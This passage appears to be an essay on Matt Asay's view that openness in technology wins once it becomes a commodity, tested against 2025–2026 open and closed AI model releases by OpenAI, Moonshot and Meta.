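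In *How much will openness matter to AI?*, published in InfoWorld on 1 December 2025, Asay asked when openness succeeds in the market. According to the passages in Briefly's piece of the same title, he argued that open source wins once everybody depends on a technology and companies see no gain in competing over it. He rejected the comforting idea that openness is inevitable. Linux won, he wrote, because the server operating system had become a commodity, not because open source was morally superior or because more people could inspect the code for bugs.

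This returns to his 2002 argument about a shared core and competing applications. Applied to AI, it implies that open models will prevail once having a better model no longer gives a company an advantage. The test is useful because observers can track competition, but it does not specify when the change will happen or how large an advantage would keep models closed.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026), the OSI predicted a future of openly released models, citing growing adoption, lower costs and narrowing gaps in performance. The last two would follow from Asay's theory as models become a commodity. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) counted 51 per cent of the 96 models it was tracking as open "in some fashion", but found no clear direction among their makers. OpenAI moved from open to closed, then released an open model again in 2025, while the Chinese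 company Moonshot adopted a more restrictive licence for its K3 model than for K2.

Meta now divides its models between the two approaches. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the October 2026 release of that model's weights under a licence with "limited commercial terms". *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. This fits Asay's theory, since Meta is sharing the weaker model and competing with the stronger one. Meta has also moved closer to the OSI's vocabulary, since its announcement describes Muse Spark Open as "open-weight" and never as open source.
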